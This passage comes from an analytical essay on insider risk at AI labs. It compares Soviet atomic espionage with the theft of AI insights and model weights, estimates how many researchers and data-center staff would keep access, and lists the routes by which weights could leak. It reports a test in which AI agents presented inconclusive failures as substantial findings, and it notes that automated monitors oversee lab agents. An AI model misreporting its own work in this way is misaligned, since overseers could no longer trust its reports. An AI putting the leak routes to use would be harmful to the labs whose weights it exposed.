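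Wellerstein thinks the saving is very hard to quantify, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the material and redid the work themselves. Many did not know it existed. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway explains that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, shared some of the reports with his chief bomb designer, Yulii Khariton, but had to hide the source from most of his staff. They still had to do the experiments and calculations, and they credited Kurchatov with remarkable intuition or assumed that another secret group was working on the same problems.

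But the reports helped Kurchatov decide which experiments were worth doing. The Americans had first planned to set off plutonium by firing one piece into another, as in their uranium bomb. They gave this up when they found that plutonium atoms split on their own too often, which would have made the bomb fizzle. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test, so learning about the problem from Fuchs probably spared them the same false start.

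American forecasts offer another rough check. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes an estimate from 1946 that weighed Soviet talent, technology, incentives and access to uranium, and predicted a bomb in about 1951. The Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949. Spying may explain the difference, but so may a mistake about any of those factors. Experts also disagreed widely. Arthur Compton, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had run the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

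If the spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years, they cut the American monopoly from five or six years to four, a serious loss of between a fifth and a third. But the Soviet Union would have had the bomb by about 1951 anyway.

### Uranium, reactors and political will

In 1941 the United States and the Soviet Union received the same secret British report on the atomic bomb within months of each other. The committee that wrote it concluded in July that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, and that building one might take two or three years. American scientists saw the report that summer, and President Roosevelt approved further work in October. That month, a Soviet agent in London sent the report to Moscow.

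Holloway says that nobody in Moscow acted on the report. German armies were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because the information from his British spies seemed too good. Kurchatov did not see the report until late 1942. In early 1945 his project probably had no more than about a thousand people. Stalin did not make the bomb his highest priority until two weeks after Hiroshima.

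Most of the work that followed was industrial. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, and over 100,000 more searched for it or mined it in the Soviet Union. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction. That left about 100,000 for the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium.

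Kurchatov had aimed for 1947, but technical problems closed the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Luck also helped the project. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found about a hundred tons of hidden uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on his first experimental reactor. The lower estimates of the time saved by all the spying are also a year, although a year saved on one reactor need not mean a year saved on the bomb.

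Wellerstein agrees that most of the work of building a bomb goes into making the fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that explodes. The Soviets had some stolen information about the processes but had to figure out most of them alone. They could not test a design until they had the plutonium for it, so the spies could have brought the test forward only by helping with production, or if the design would otherwise have taken longer than the plutonium. This is a reason to doubt the higher estimates of how much time the spies saved.

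Winston Churchill took a similar view in November 1945, before Fuchs was exposed. He told the House of Commons that the secrets worth keeping were America's production methods, which nobody could give away by "sending over formulas" (Shapin, 2021, *Loose Talk*). Shapin thinks that spying may have helped the Soviet Union and China, but that both could have developed the science and technology without it.

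The hydrogen bomb comes closer to a controlled comparison. After Fuchs passed on the Super design in 1948, the Soviets set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs, but only Yakov Zeldovich's received the stolen design. Andrei Sakharov, who worked in Igor Tamm's group, devised the layered bomb that the Soviets tested in 1953, and Holloway has found no evidence that intelligence helped him. The Americans found nearly all of the Super's important assumptions wrong within months of deciding to build it in 1950, according to a secret history by Hans Bethe cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The group with the stolen design did not succeed first, but two groups are too few to prove much, and Sakharov was an exceptional physicist.

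### Skill that documents leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill learned by doing, which is hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that it is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They claimed that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a limited sense have uninvented the bomb, because anyone who wanted it back would have to reinvent part of it. A country that steals the plans is in much the same position, because it has the documents without the designers' experience.

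Their evidence includes the first designers' surprise at how hard the work was. In a summary for The Independent, they repeat the physicist Edward Teller's story that his colleague Eugene Wigner advised him not to join Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy once the plutonium or uranium was available. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

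Later designers took a long time to train. According to Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people that skilled. Computer simulations could not replace them. Designers were often happy if a test came within 25% of the prediction, so they needed judgment to know whether a small design change would matter.

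Dennis also describes several programs that had the plans but lacked the experience:

- Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, and Fuchs himself came home to work for it. It still ran into problems copying the American bomb and developed a slightly different one.
- In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, with full access to Los Alamos's secrets. Its first two tests fizzled. One did not even knock down the tower that held the device, and staff tried to pull it down with a jeep while observers from Los Alamos watched.
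- China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. The gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb.

Pakistan is the most striking case because it apparently had both the plans and the material, but Dennis relies on news reports for it. The Livermore case is better documented but less clear, since the designers there deliberately tried new materials and techniques, and experienced people might have failed with them too.

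The Soviet and British cases also count against the stronger versions of the argument. Both countries had to rediscover the Americans' methods, yet each exploded a bomb at its first attempt. The Soviets were short of uranium and reactors as well as experience, so nobody can tell how much of their delay came from missing skill. Dennis himself concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons program and makes it more expensive, but probably does not stop it.

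A country can shorten the delay by hiring someone who already has the skill. In the 1930s, physicists who had read every paper on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often could not build one without help from a former student of its inventor. Skill can also be built into a machine. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a device that does it.

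### What a stolen insight is worth in months

An AI company that steals a training method still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. It also has limited time, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the insight's shelf life, before a better method replaces the insight or other companies discover it themselves. That may take weeks or years. Sometimes a product reveals the idea. After one company showed that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, performed well, others knew they were worth building. The bombing of Hiroshima had similarly shown that an atomic bomb was possible.

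The past rate of progress gives a rough way to put a value on one insight. Suppose that better algorithms make AI training three times as efficient each year, close to the historical average. A rival steals a trick that doubles efficiency. It saves the time that it would have needed to double efficiency by itself:

time saved = ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months

A given improvement saves less time when algorithms are progressing faster. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the same trick would save ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.39 years, or about 4.6 months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

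Suppose that AI systems make the leader's research five times as fast while the rival continues at the old pace of threefold yearly progress. The leader then achieves another doubling in about six and a half weeks. The rival also makes some progress in that time, so the gap takes about eight weeks to return to its size before the theft. But the rival still reaches every later stage 7.6 months sooner than it would have without the theft.

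How much the theft matters therefore depends on what the leader is trying to prevent. If the leader only needs to stay ahead, it loses about two months. If the danger begins when a rival's model reaches some fixed level, such as being able to carry out serious cyberattacks, the rival gets there 7.6 months early, however fast the leader moves.

These figures probably overstate the rival's gain. The rival might have found the trick in a public paper a month later, or the trick might depend on other methods that the rival doesn't have. Its engineers would also need time to make the trick work. If that took two months and they could do nothing else meanwhile, the saving would fall from 7.6 months to 5.6, or from 4.6 to 2.6 in the faster case. Tacit knowledge would then matter more as progress sped up, because the same delay would cancel a larger share of the saving.

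A spy who reports every month is much more valuable than a single theft. In the example, the leader makes five months of ordinary progress each calendar month. If the spy can pass on a fifth of that in usable form, and none of it duplicates the rival's own work, the rival gains an extra month of progress every month. Within eight months the spy has helped the rival more than the stolen trick did, and after a year the spy has saved it a full year of work. The rival now works at twice its old speed, but the leader works at five times the rival's old speed and keeps pulling away. To keep up, the rival would need four-fifths of everything the leader discovers.

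### Stealing the researcher as well as the research

So far the thief has had to supply its own skill, but stolen weights could change that. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as information that people can store, copy and transfer in documents or computer files. The skill of a model that can do AI research has features of both. Nobody may be able to write down how the model chooses a promising experiment or notices that a training run is going wrong, but whatever skill it has is stored in its weights, which are a file that can be copied.

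A rival that copied the AI models would be like a laboratory that buys the DNA-copying machine, and would not have to spend ten years training a designer. If the stolen model made the rival's research three times as fast, the rival would gain two extra months of progress every month, and in under four months it would have gained more time than the efficiency trick was worth. The tacit knowledge argument is therefore much weaker when models are stolen than when documents are.

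The model might still be less useful to the thief than to the leader. It may have learned to work with the leader's internal software, data and chips. Its training would also leave out any later discoveries, and with research moving at five times the normal speed, there would soon be many.

The rival would also need enough chips. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies, and those copies would compete for chips with the experiments they proposed. Dean's forecast assumes that some such gap remains even after OpenBrain's best model is stolen, with AI speeding up China's research less than half as much as OpenBrain's. Because this is an assumption in a scenario, it illustrates the limit but doesn't prove it.

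Training the next model is harder still. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the threefold gain from algorithms. Together they give about fifteenfold growth a year. Suppose the rival with a tenth of the chips stole all the leader's insights. Its methods would be as good, but its largest training run would be a tenth of the size. At that rate of growth, it would need ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months, to train a model as good as the leader's current one. Stealing the weights would give it that model at once, but it would face the same problem with the leader's next model unless it could steal that too.

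Better algorithms can make up for some missing hardware, but even DeepSeek seems to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its computers. Few organizations could afford that, so most thieves could do little with a stolen research model beyond running some copies or selling it. The thieves that could do more are large companies and states, which can also spend the most on recruiting an insider.

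## How many researchers, managers and executives would remain

If Dean's forecast is right, a state that tried to recruit an insider at OpenBrain in December 2027 would have about 100 people with privileged access to choose from. Real companies are still growing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, even though Claude took over most of the company's programming in that period. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* took the staff figures from the company's filing for its stock market listing. Whether the research staff eventually shrinks depends on what AI systems still cannot do and on how the company uses the time they save.

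### What people still do in AI research

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

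Nothing that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. So even the 26% needed supervisors. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, and the models could easily have missed help that people gave in conversation and never wrote down.

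OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved.

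The agents still needed a lot of help, with people stepping in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to get this figure and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. It also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also says directly that people still choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to expand, halt or release a system.

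Both companies were assessing their own products. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran an independent test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, additional computing credits and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference.

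The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented inconclusive failures as substantial findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems, the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished hours early, with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

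A good research lead would probably have seen early that the data was insufficient and told the agents to start again, so the test is useful evidence about which people a laboratory would still need. But it covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes in a second run on one of the questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the agents' judgment may have improved.

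Agents do much better when a computer can check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues cite several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, for example by making a small language model train faster. Software maintenance can also be checked to some extent, because programmers can test whether a repair works. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of the programming toolkit Bun, and Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, demonstrated a bot that helps maintain Bun, according to InfoQ (2026). Another speaker at the event said that the slow parts of software engineering were now the ones that are hard to verify, such as design quality and security review. Anthropic is training its models to do that work too.

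### More code and more staff

In the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Anthropic kept hiring, though it could have let most of its engineers go if it had wanted only as much code as before.

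The total of 5,300 includes salespeople, lawyers and everyone else, so the research staff may have grown more slowly than the company. Revenue per employee also rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Automation has not reduced Anthropic's total number of employees so far, though the company might have hired more people without it.

Anthropic's output of code has grown much faster than its models have improved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (November 2026). People remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

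METR's estimate is rough. The true speedup could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful before the report came out. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

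These figures have different starting points, so they are hard to compare exactly, but the gap between 45 times the code and perhaps twice the progress is large. One reason is that people still have to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the main constraint inside Anthropic. Some of the extra code may also be of little use, since it is now easy to write a program for an idea that will probably fail. And if improvements get harder to find as models advance, doubling the pace could take much more than twice the research.

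The staff who remain will probably be those who get the most out of AI, and they are often experts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. At OpenAI, a few researchers run many agents at once while most use them more sparingly, according to Fortune (2026). A researcher with a dozen agents hands out tasks, checks results and decides what to stop, which is much of a manager's job. If the company cut its staff, it would have good reason to keep such people, who would also know a great deal about its research.

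### Decisions that people would keep

Some decisions will probably stay with people even if AI systems become good enough to make them, because the law requires a responsible person or because the owners want to keep control. The table gives a rough list of these decisions and the knowledge each requires.

| Decision | Why people would probably keep it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| How much to spend on chips and data centers | A mistake could ruin the company | Costs, expected revenue, and how much more computing power would improve the models |
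| Whether to release, scale up or pause a model | The company is responsible for the harm it does | Test results, and how far to trust them |
| What to tell investors and regulators | Individuals can be liable for false statements | Results, finances and known risks |
| What the research is meant to achieve | Owners want to control the company's purpose | What the models can do now and might do soon |
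| Which lines of research get computing power | AI systems may waste it on dead ends | The main methods, at least in outline |
| Whether a surprising result is real | AI systems may misjudge their own work | The method and the experiment in detail |

Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint. Its directors could ask an AI system which contracts to sign, but investors would still want to know which people were responsible for the spending.

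The law also requires some people to remain. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, requires company directors to be human. Under American securities law, the chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors must sign a filing like Anthropic's, and investors can sue them if it is misleading. The first of the 88 risks in Anthropic's filing is that its models may act in harmful ways that nobody directed. The signers need a good account of how the models behave, but they don't need to know how to train one.

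Very few people need to hold final control. Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can settle an ordinary question. One check on them is a separate trust that elects a majority of the board, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's detailed commentary on the filing. Even with a full board and a large management team, the people who make the first four kinds of decision in the table would probably number in the dozens, and a company that ran 20 times as many experiments would not need proportionally more directors.

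A research lead who chooses between two training methods has to understand roughly how both work, and one who checks a strange result may need to know every detail. If AI systems produce more ideas and results, research leads will have more to judge. They are also the people most likely to keep privileged access.

In practice, top executives may learn methods as well as results. A chief executive who needs only a one-page summary can still ask for the full recipe, and few employees would refuse. Executives may also hold valuable secrets without knowing any training method. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts to METR's report. He wrote that an exact account of what was speeding up the research could give others "a roadmap". A manager who knows how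 the company automated its research could give a rival the same information.

### Why automating 95% of the work might not reduce the staff

Suppose that a laboratory has 2,000 researchers and that AI systems take over 95% of their work. If the laboratory wants only the same output as before, it needs 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 people. But if its output grows twentyfold, the remaining 5% of the work grows twentyfold too:

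people needed = original staff × share of work left to people × growth in output

2,000 × 0.05 × 20 = 2,000

If each project takes a researcher a twentieth of the time it used to, the same researcher can handle 20 times as many projects, so the original staff of 2,000 could support at most 20 times the old output. The laboratory can keep the old output with 100 people, produce 20 times as much with all 2,000, or choose something in between. Dismissing half of the 2,000 would halve the new output.

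This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. The limit is much lower when AI takes over less of the work. One reader discussing an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a case in which coding takes half of researchers' time and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, the researchers could finish at most twice as many projects. That happens to match METR's estimate for Anthropic, though the real causes are surely more complicated.

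A company in a close race has a reason to keep more people for their output, even if its secrets are less safe as a result. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In the example, cutting the staff from 2,000 to 100 for secrecy would reduce the possible output by 95%, far more than the 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner thought worth accepting.

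A shortage of chips might reduce the staff more than automation alone would. Running 20 times as many experiments might take nearly 20 times as many chips, unless the experiments became smaller. If the laboratory had enough chips for only five times its old output, it would need 2,000 × 0.05 × 5 = 500 people, and the other 1,500 would add little. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other limits disappear.

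The number could fall to 100 while output grew twentyfold only if people's share of the work dropped from 5% to 0.25%. AI systems would have to do nearly all the judging and reviewing as well as the coding, and the company would have to trust AI to check AI. It already does this in some areas. Raj reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Automated monitors checked every action before it took effect, and people looked at only about 50 of the most serious cases a week. But those monitors look for dangerous behavior, which is different from judging whether an experiment was worth running.

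Dean's forecast requires a much bigger change. In the year to December 2027, OpenBrain's research becomes 500 times as fast, while the number of people with privileged access falls to a twentieth. If those people did all the remaining human research, each would have to support 10,000 times as much progress as a year before. The Decoder reports that in a scenario Anthropic published in June 2026, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That is 100 to 1,000 times as much work per person, and even the upper figure is a tenth of the increase implied by Dean's forecast.

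Dean's 100 people are not the whole research staff, so the comparison is a little unfair to him. A laboratory could keep 2,000 supervisors, give each a narrow area, and still have only 100 people with privileged access. This arrangement seems more likely than a research staff of 100, at least until AI systems can judge research about as well as they carry it out. A rival could approach any of the 2,000, but most of them could reveal only a small part of the work.

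## How many people the hardware, buildings and security would need

An AI-run laboratory would depend on hundreds of thousands of chips in large data centers, and on the equipment that powers and cools them. People would have to be on site to repair broken servers. Those who maintain this hardware would need to know almost nothing about the research, but many of them would work within reach of the machines that hold the model weights.

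### What the staff do, and how many a site employs

When an AI chip, cable or drive fails, monitoring software takes the server out of use. A technician then finds the server, replaces the faulty part and tests the server. Electricians and mechanics maintain the transformers, generators, pumps and fans, while other workers unload deliveries, clean the halls and guard the gates. Oracle runs a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI's Stargate project. Data Center Dynamics found Oracle advertising there for three site leads, an engineer to test new equipment, a physical security manager and at least 35 technicians.

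Estimates of the permanent staff at the Abilene site run from 57 to almost 1,700. The low figure is a guaranteed minimum, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), and the city's development corporation expected 100 skilled jobs from the first phase alone. A journalist interviewed by Texas Standard put the total at about 300, roughly the staff of a large Walmart. The high figure comes from Oracle (2025) and includes a nearby expansion. Tax breaks give companies a reason to promise few jobs in a contract and advertise more to the public. Abilene gave the project an 85% discount on property taxes for two decades, Gizmodo reports.

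The figures for Colossus, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), are just as uncertain. The head of the local chamber of commerce told WREG that the first phase was growing to about 320 permanent jobs, and Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* promises up to 500. Oligarch Watch's *Imported talent, local pollution* (2026) found only 99 apparent employees online. That is probably an undercount, because many guards and technicians work for contractors or have no public profile.

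Construction crews are much larger. Oracle counted more than 6,400 construction workers a day at Abilene. Meta expects to need 7,500 people to build its Hyperion site in Louisiana and 1,000 to run it, according to Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. Such projections can change quickly. The Albuquerque Journal reports that the developers of a site in New Mexico predicted up to 750 permanent jobs, and that Oracle later doubled the figure to 1,500. For a very large site, 300 to 1,000 permanent workers seems a reasonable range, though Oracle (2026) claims that its sites typically employ more than 1,000.

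Builders eventually leave, but if a site keeps growing, they may work there for years alongside running machines. SpaceXAI's second Memphis site is already operating, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects that its computing power will grow by almost two-thirds by early 2027.

### How often the hardware breaks

Meta published an unusually detailed record of failures during the training of its Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. The training stopped 466 times, of which 47 were planned. Meta attributed about 78% of the other 419 interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults:

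419 × 0.78 / 54 = about 6 hardware interruptions a day

Faulty GPUs were the largest single cause, with 148 interruptions. That is 35% of the total, although the paper's table gives 30%.

Hardware has since become more reliable in at least one case. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware again caused 78% of them. The Llama 3 rate was 3.8, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. Meta had fixed some of the GPU faults and was removing malfunctioning chips sooner.

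But larger clusters may fail more often than their size alone would suggest. At the newer rate, 100,000 GPUs should have about 29 interruptions a day. Salpekar and colleagues instead report one every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. Even very reliable parts fail often when there are so many of them. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of network links that last five years on average. With 100,000 of them, one would fail about every 26 minutes.

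These rates can be scaled to Colossus 2, a current site. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia GPU. If each of its newer chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s, the site has around 450,000 chips. The table assumes eight GPUs per server. It also assumes that 78% of interruptions come from hardware, except in the last row, which starts from a hardware failure rate. That rate, from IBM, appears in *ReviveMoE* (2026), and the calculation assumes that it refers to servers.

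| Source of the rate | Hardware failures a day per 100,000 GPUs | Scaled to 450,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 37 | 166 |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 22 | 101 |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 62 | 281 |
| IBM, 2–5% a month | 8–21 | 38–94 |

The highest estimate of the failure rate is about seven times the lowest. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 GPUs whose failure rate also varied sevenfold over time, so a site needs enough technicians for weeks with many failures as well as average ones. None of these rates comes from the newer chips at Colossus 2.

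The number of interruptions can also differ from the number of repairs. Software often solves the problem by restarting a server or moving the work to a spare, and the Llama 3 team had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in 54 days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 44,000 failures in three months at the Chinese company. Only 311 were GPU memory errors, unavailable GPUs or disk faults. Many others had less obvious causes. Of 62 cases in which a program tried to use memory illegally, 41 were errors in the users' code. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes that operators also remove suspicious servers as a precaution. But a backup power supply can break without stopping any work, and someone still has to replace it.

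### From repairs to technicians

Suppose that every hardware failure in the table needs a repair, and that a repair takes two hours, including the search for the server and the tests afterwards. With eight-hour shifts, five days a week for each person and work going on every day, the site would need:

technicians = repairs a day × 2 / 8 × 7/5

This gives 35 people for 100 repairs a day and 98 for 280. The bottom of IBM's range gives only 13. Two hours per repair is a guess, and four hours would double these numbers. Even so, a few hundred technicians could probably maintain one of the largest AI sites in the world.

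A laboratory could also make repairs less urgent. Salpekar and colleagues divided a training job into groups of thousands of GPUs, so that the others could keep working while one group recovered. If a failure no longer stops the whole job, a technician can come later, perhaps with an escort. At the failure rate of the later Meta job, a laboratory that admitted repair crews only once a month would have about 5% of its servers out of action by the end of the month, and about half that on average over the month. It might accept that loss for better security.

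The loss would be larger when dozens of chips have to work as a unit. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* calculates that when GPUs work in groups of 64, failures in slightly more than 0.1% of them can make 6% of a cluster unavailable. Cooling and power failures also usually need repair in less than a month.

Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, or about five allowing for vacations and sick leave. A site with 15 posts would need about 75 guards. The strict rules that RAND describes for levels 4 and 5 would require more people to search staff, escort visitors and carry approved material between compartments.

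### What robots could do by late 2026

Robots already do some of the simpler work. Meta uses machines that move heavy server racks and track inventory at several sites, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers. The inventory robots can have trouble with corners and cables, and their cameras cannot tell a green warning light from a red one. Workers have to move some of them between buildings by hand.

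Dog-like robots also patrol a few data centers. Novva, a data center company, uses them at its main site in Utah to look for overheating equipment and alert staff, according to Jacobs's *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*. One robot manufacturer has robots patrolling the perimeters of a "handful" of data centers, but says they help guards rather than replace them.

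Robot repairs are mostly still at the trial stage. Since June 2025 Meta has tested two-armed robots on network cables in Iowa, where they work under supervision and more slowly than people. It is also testing robots that restart servers or push loose components back into place. Microsoft has gone a little further in the laboratory, where one robot arm moves cables aside while another plugs in a network component. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that she had seen many pilots but "no provable working solution."

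A Meta worker thought that a successful cable robot could remove up to 80% of the work in some jobs. If robots took over that much of the repair work in the earlier example, about 20 technicians would be needed instead of 98. But 75 guards and perhaps a hundred or more electricians, mechanics and cleaners would remain, and the robots would need maintenance too. Microsoft has a strong commercial reason to develop repair robots, because repairs now take many technicians and can leave equipment out of service for days. An AI-run laboratory might also be able to speed up the robotics research.

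### Administrators and the people who trace difficult faults

Most people at a site can touch a server but cannot log in to it. A stolen GPU contains no usable weights, because its working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Storage drives are a bigger concern. During training, software regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model that let work resume after a failure. Checkpoints often run to terabytes, according to Wan and colleagues, and a single drive might hold part of one.

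Encryption would make the piece useless to anyone without the key, but the laboratory has to encrypt its data from the start. In the later Meta job, a software fault made some drives read-only. Staff cannot erase such a drive by writing over it, so they would have to destroy it if its contents were not encrypted.

System administrators manage accounts, permissions and storage, so one with enough authority can copy the weights, or give someone else permission to copy them, without touching the hardware. Security engineers, who investigate break-ins, often need similarly broad access. AI systems could take over most of this work, but somebody would still need emergency access in case those systems failed, locked everyone out or came under suspicion. Companies rarely publish how many people hold such access. A laboratory that kept two administrators and two security engineers on duty at all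 times would need about 20 people, and today's laboratories probably have many more.

Diagnosing some hardware faults also requires knowledge of the model. A damaged chip may keep running but produce wrong numbers. In one of Meta's training jobs, seven servers caused 37 interruptions of this kind, and finding those servers took from several hours to several days. In one case, engineers noticed that 32 of the model's two trillion numbers had suddenly become enormous. They used a map of how the model was spread across the machines to work out which server had produced those numbers. An engineer who can do this sees some of the weights and learns part of the model's design.

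Software may eventually do this job alone. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, their tool picked out the right server 97.8% of the time. But those failures made the training hang, which is easier to notice than a wrong number.

### Insiders who work for other companies

The laboratory may employ few of these people itself. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the site, Oracle runs it and OpenAI uses the computers. The company that owns the computers can also be a competitor. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing power of SpaceXAI's first Memphis site. SpaceXAI owns the chips and also makes its own AI models. Anthropic can encrypt the weights it stores there, but the chips have to decrypt them to run a model. The security of the weights therefore depends partly on SpaceXAI's hardware and on how well SpaceXAI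 controls its staff.

Equipment vendors send people too. IBM found that many of its hardware failures needed repair by the vendor. A vendor's technicians may visit several AI companies in the same month. A laboratory could rely on them less by keeping more spare parts and training its own technicians, but vendors know their newest equipment best.

Power companies have no reason to enter the server halls, but they can still learn something from outside. The Llama 3 team noticed that the data center's power use could jump or fall by tens of megawatts when training started, stopped or paused to save a checkpoint. Someone watching the power supply could therefore tell roughly when a large training job was running, though not what the model was learning.

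Companies that design and make chips employ tens of thousands of people. Few of them know anything about a particular laboratory, although engineers who adapt a chip for a large customer may learn what kinds of model that customer plans to build. Employees could also tamper with chips before delivery, which is a different danger from leaking and would take much more preparation.

### Headcount and access by function

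The table is for a laboratory that uses one very large data center. An asterisk marks guesses that are not based on a published count.

| Function | Rough headcount | Physical access | Access to weights | Access to insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction crews on a growing site | 3,000–7,500 | Unfinished halls, sometimes next to working ones | None | None |
| Repair technicians, including vendors' | 15–100* | Servers, drives and cables | Unencrypted drives, or through tampering | Very little |
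| Power, cooling, delivery and cleaning staff | 100–800* | Most of the building | None directly | Very little |
| Guards | 50–150* | Nearly everywhere | None directly | Only what they overhear |
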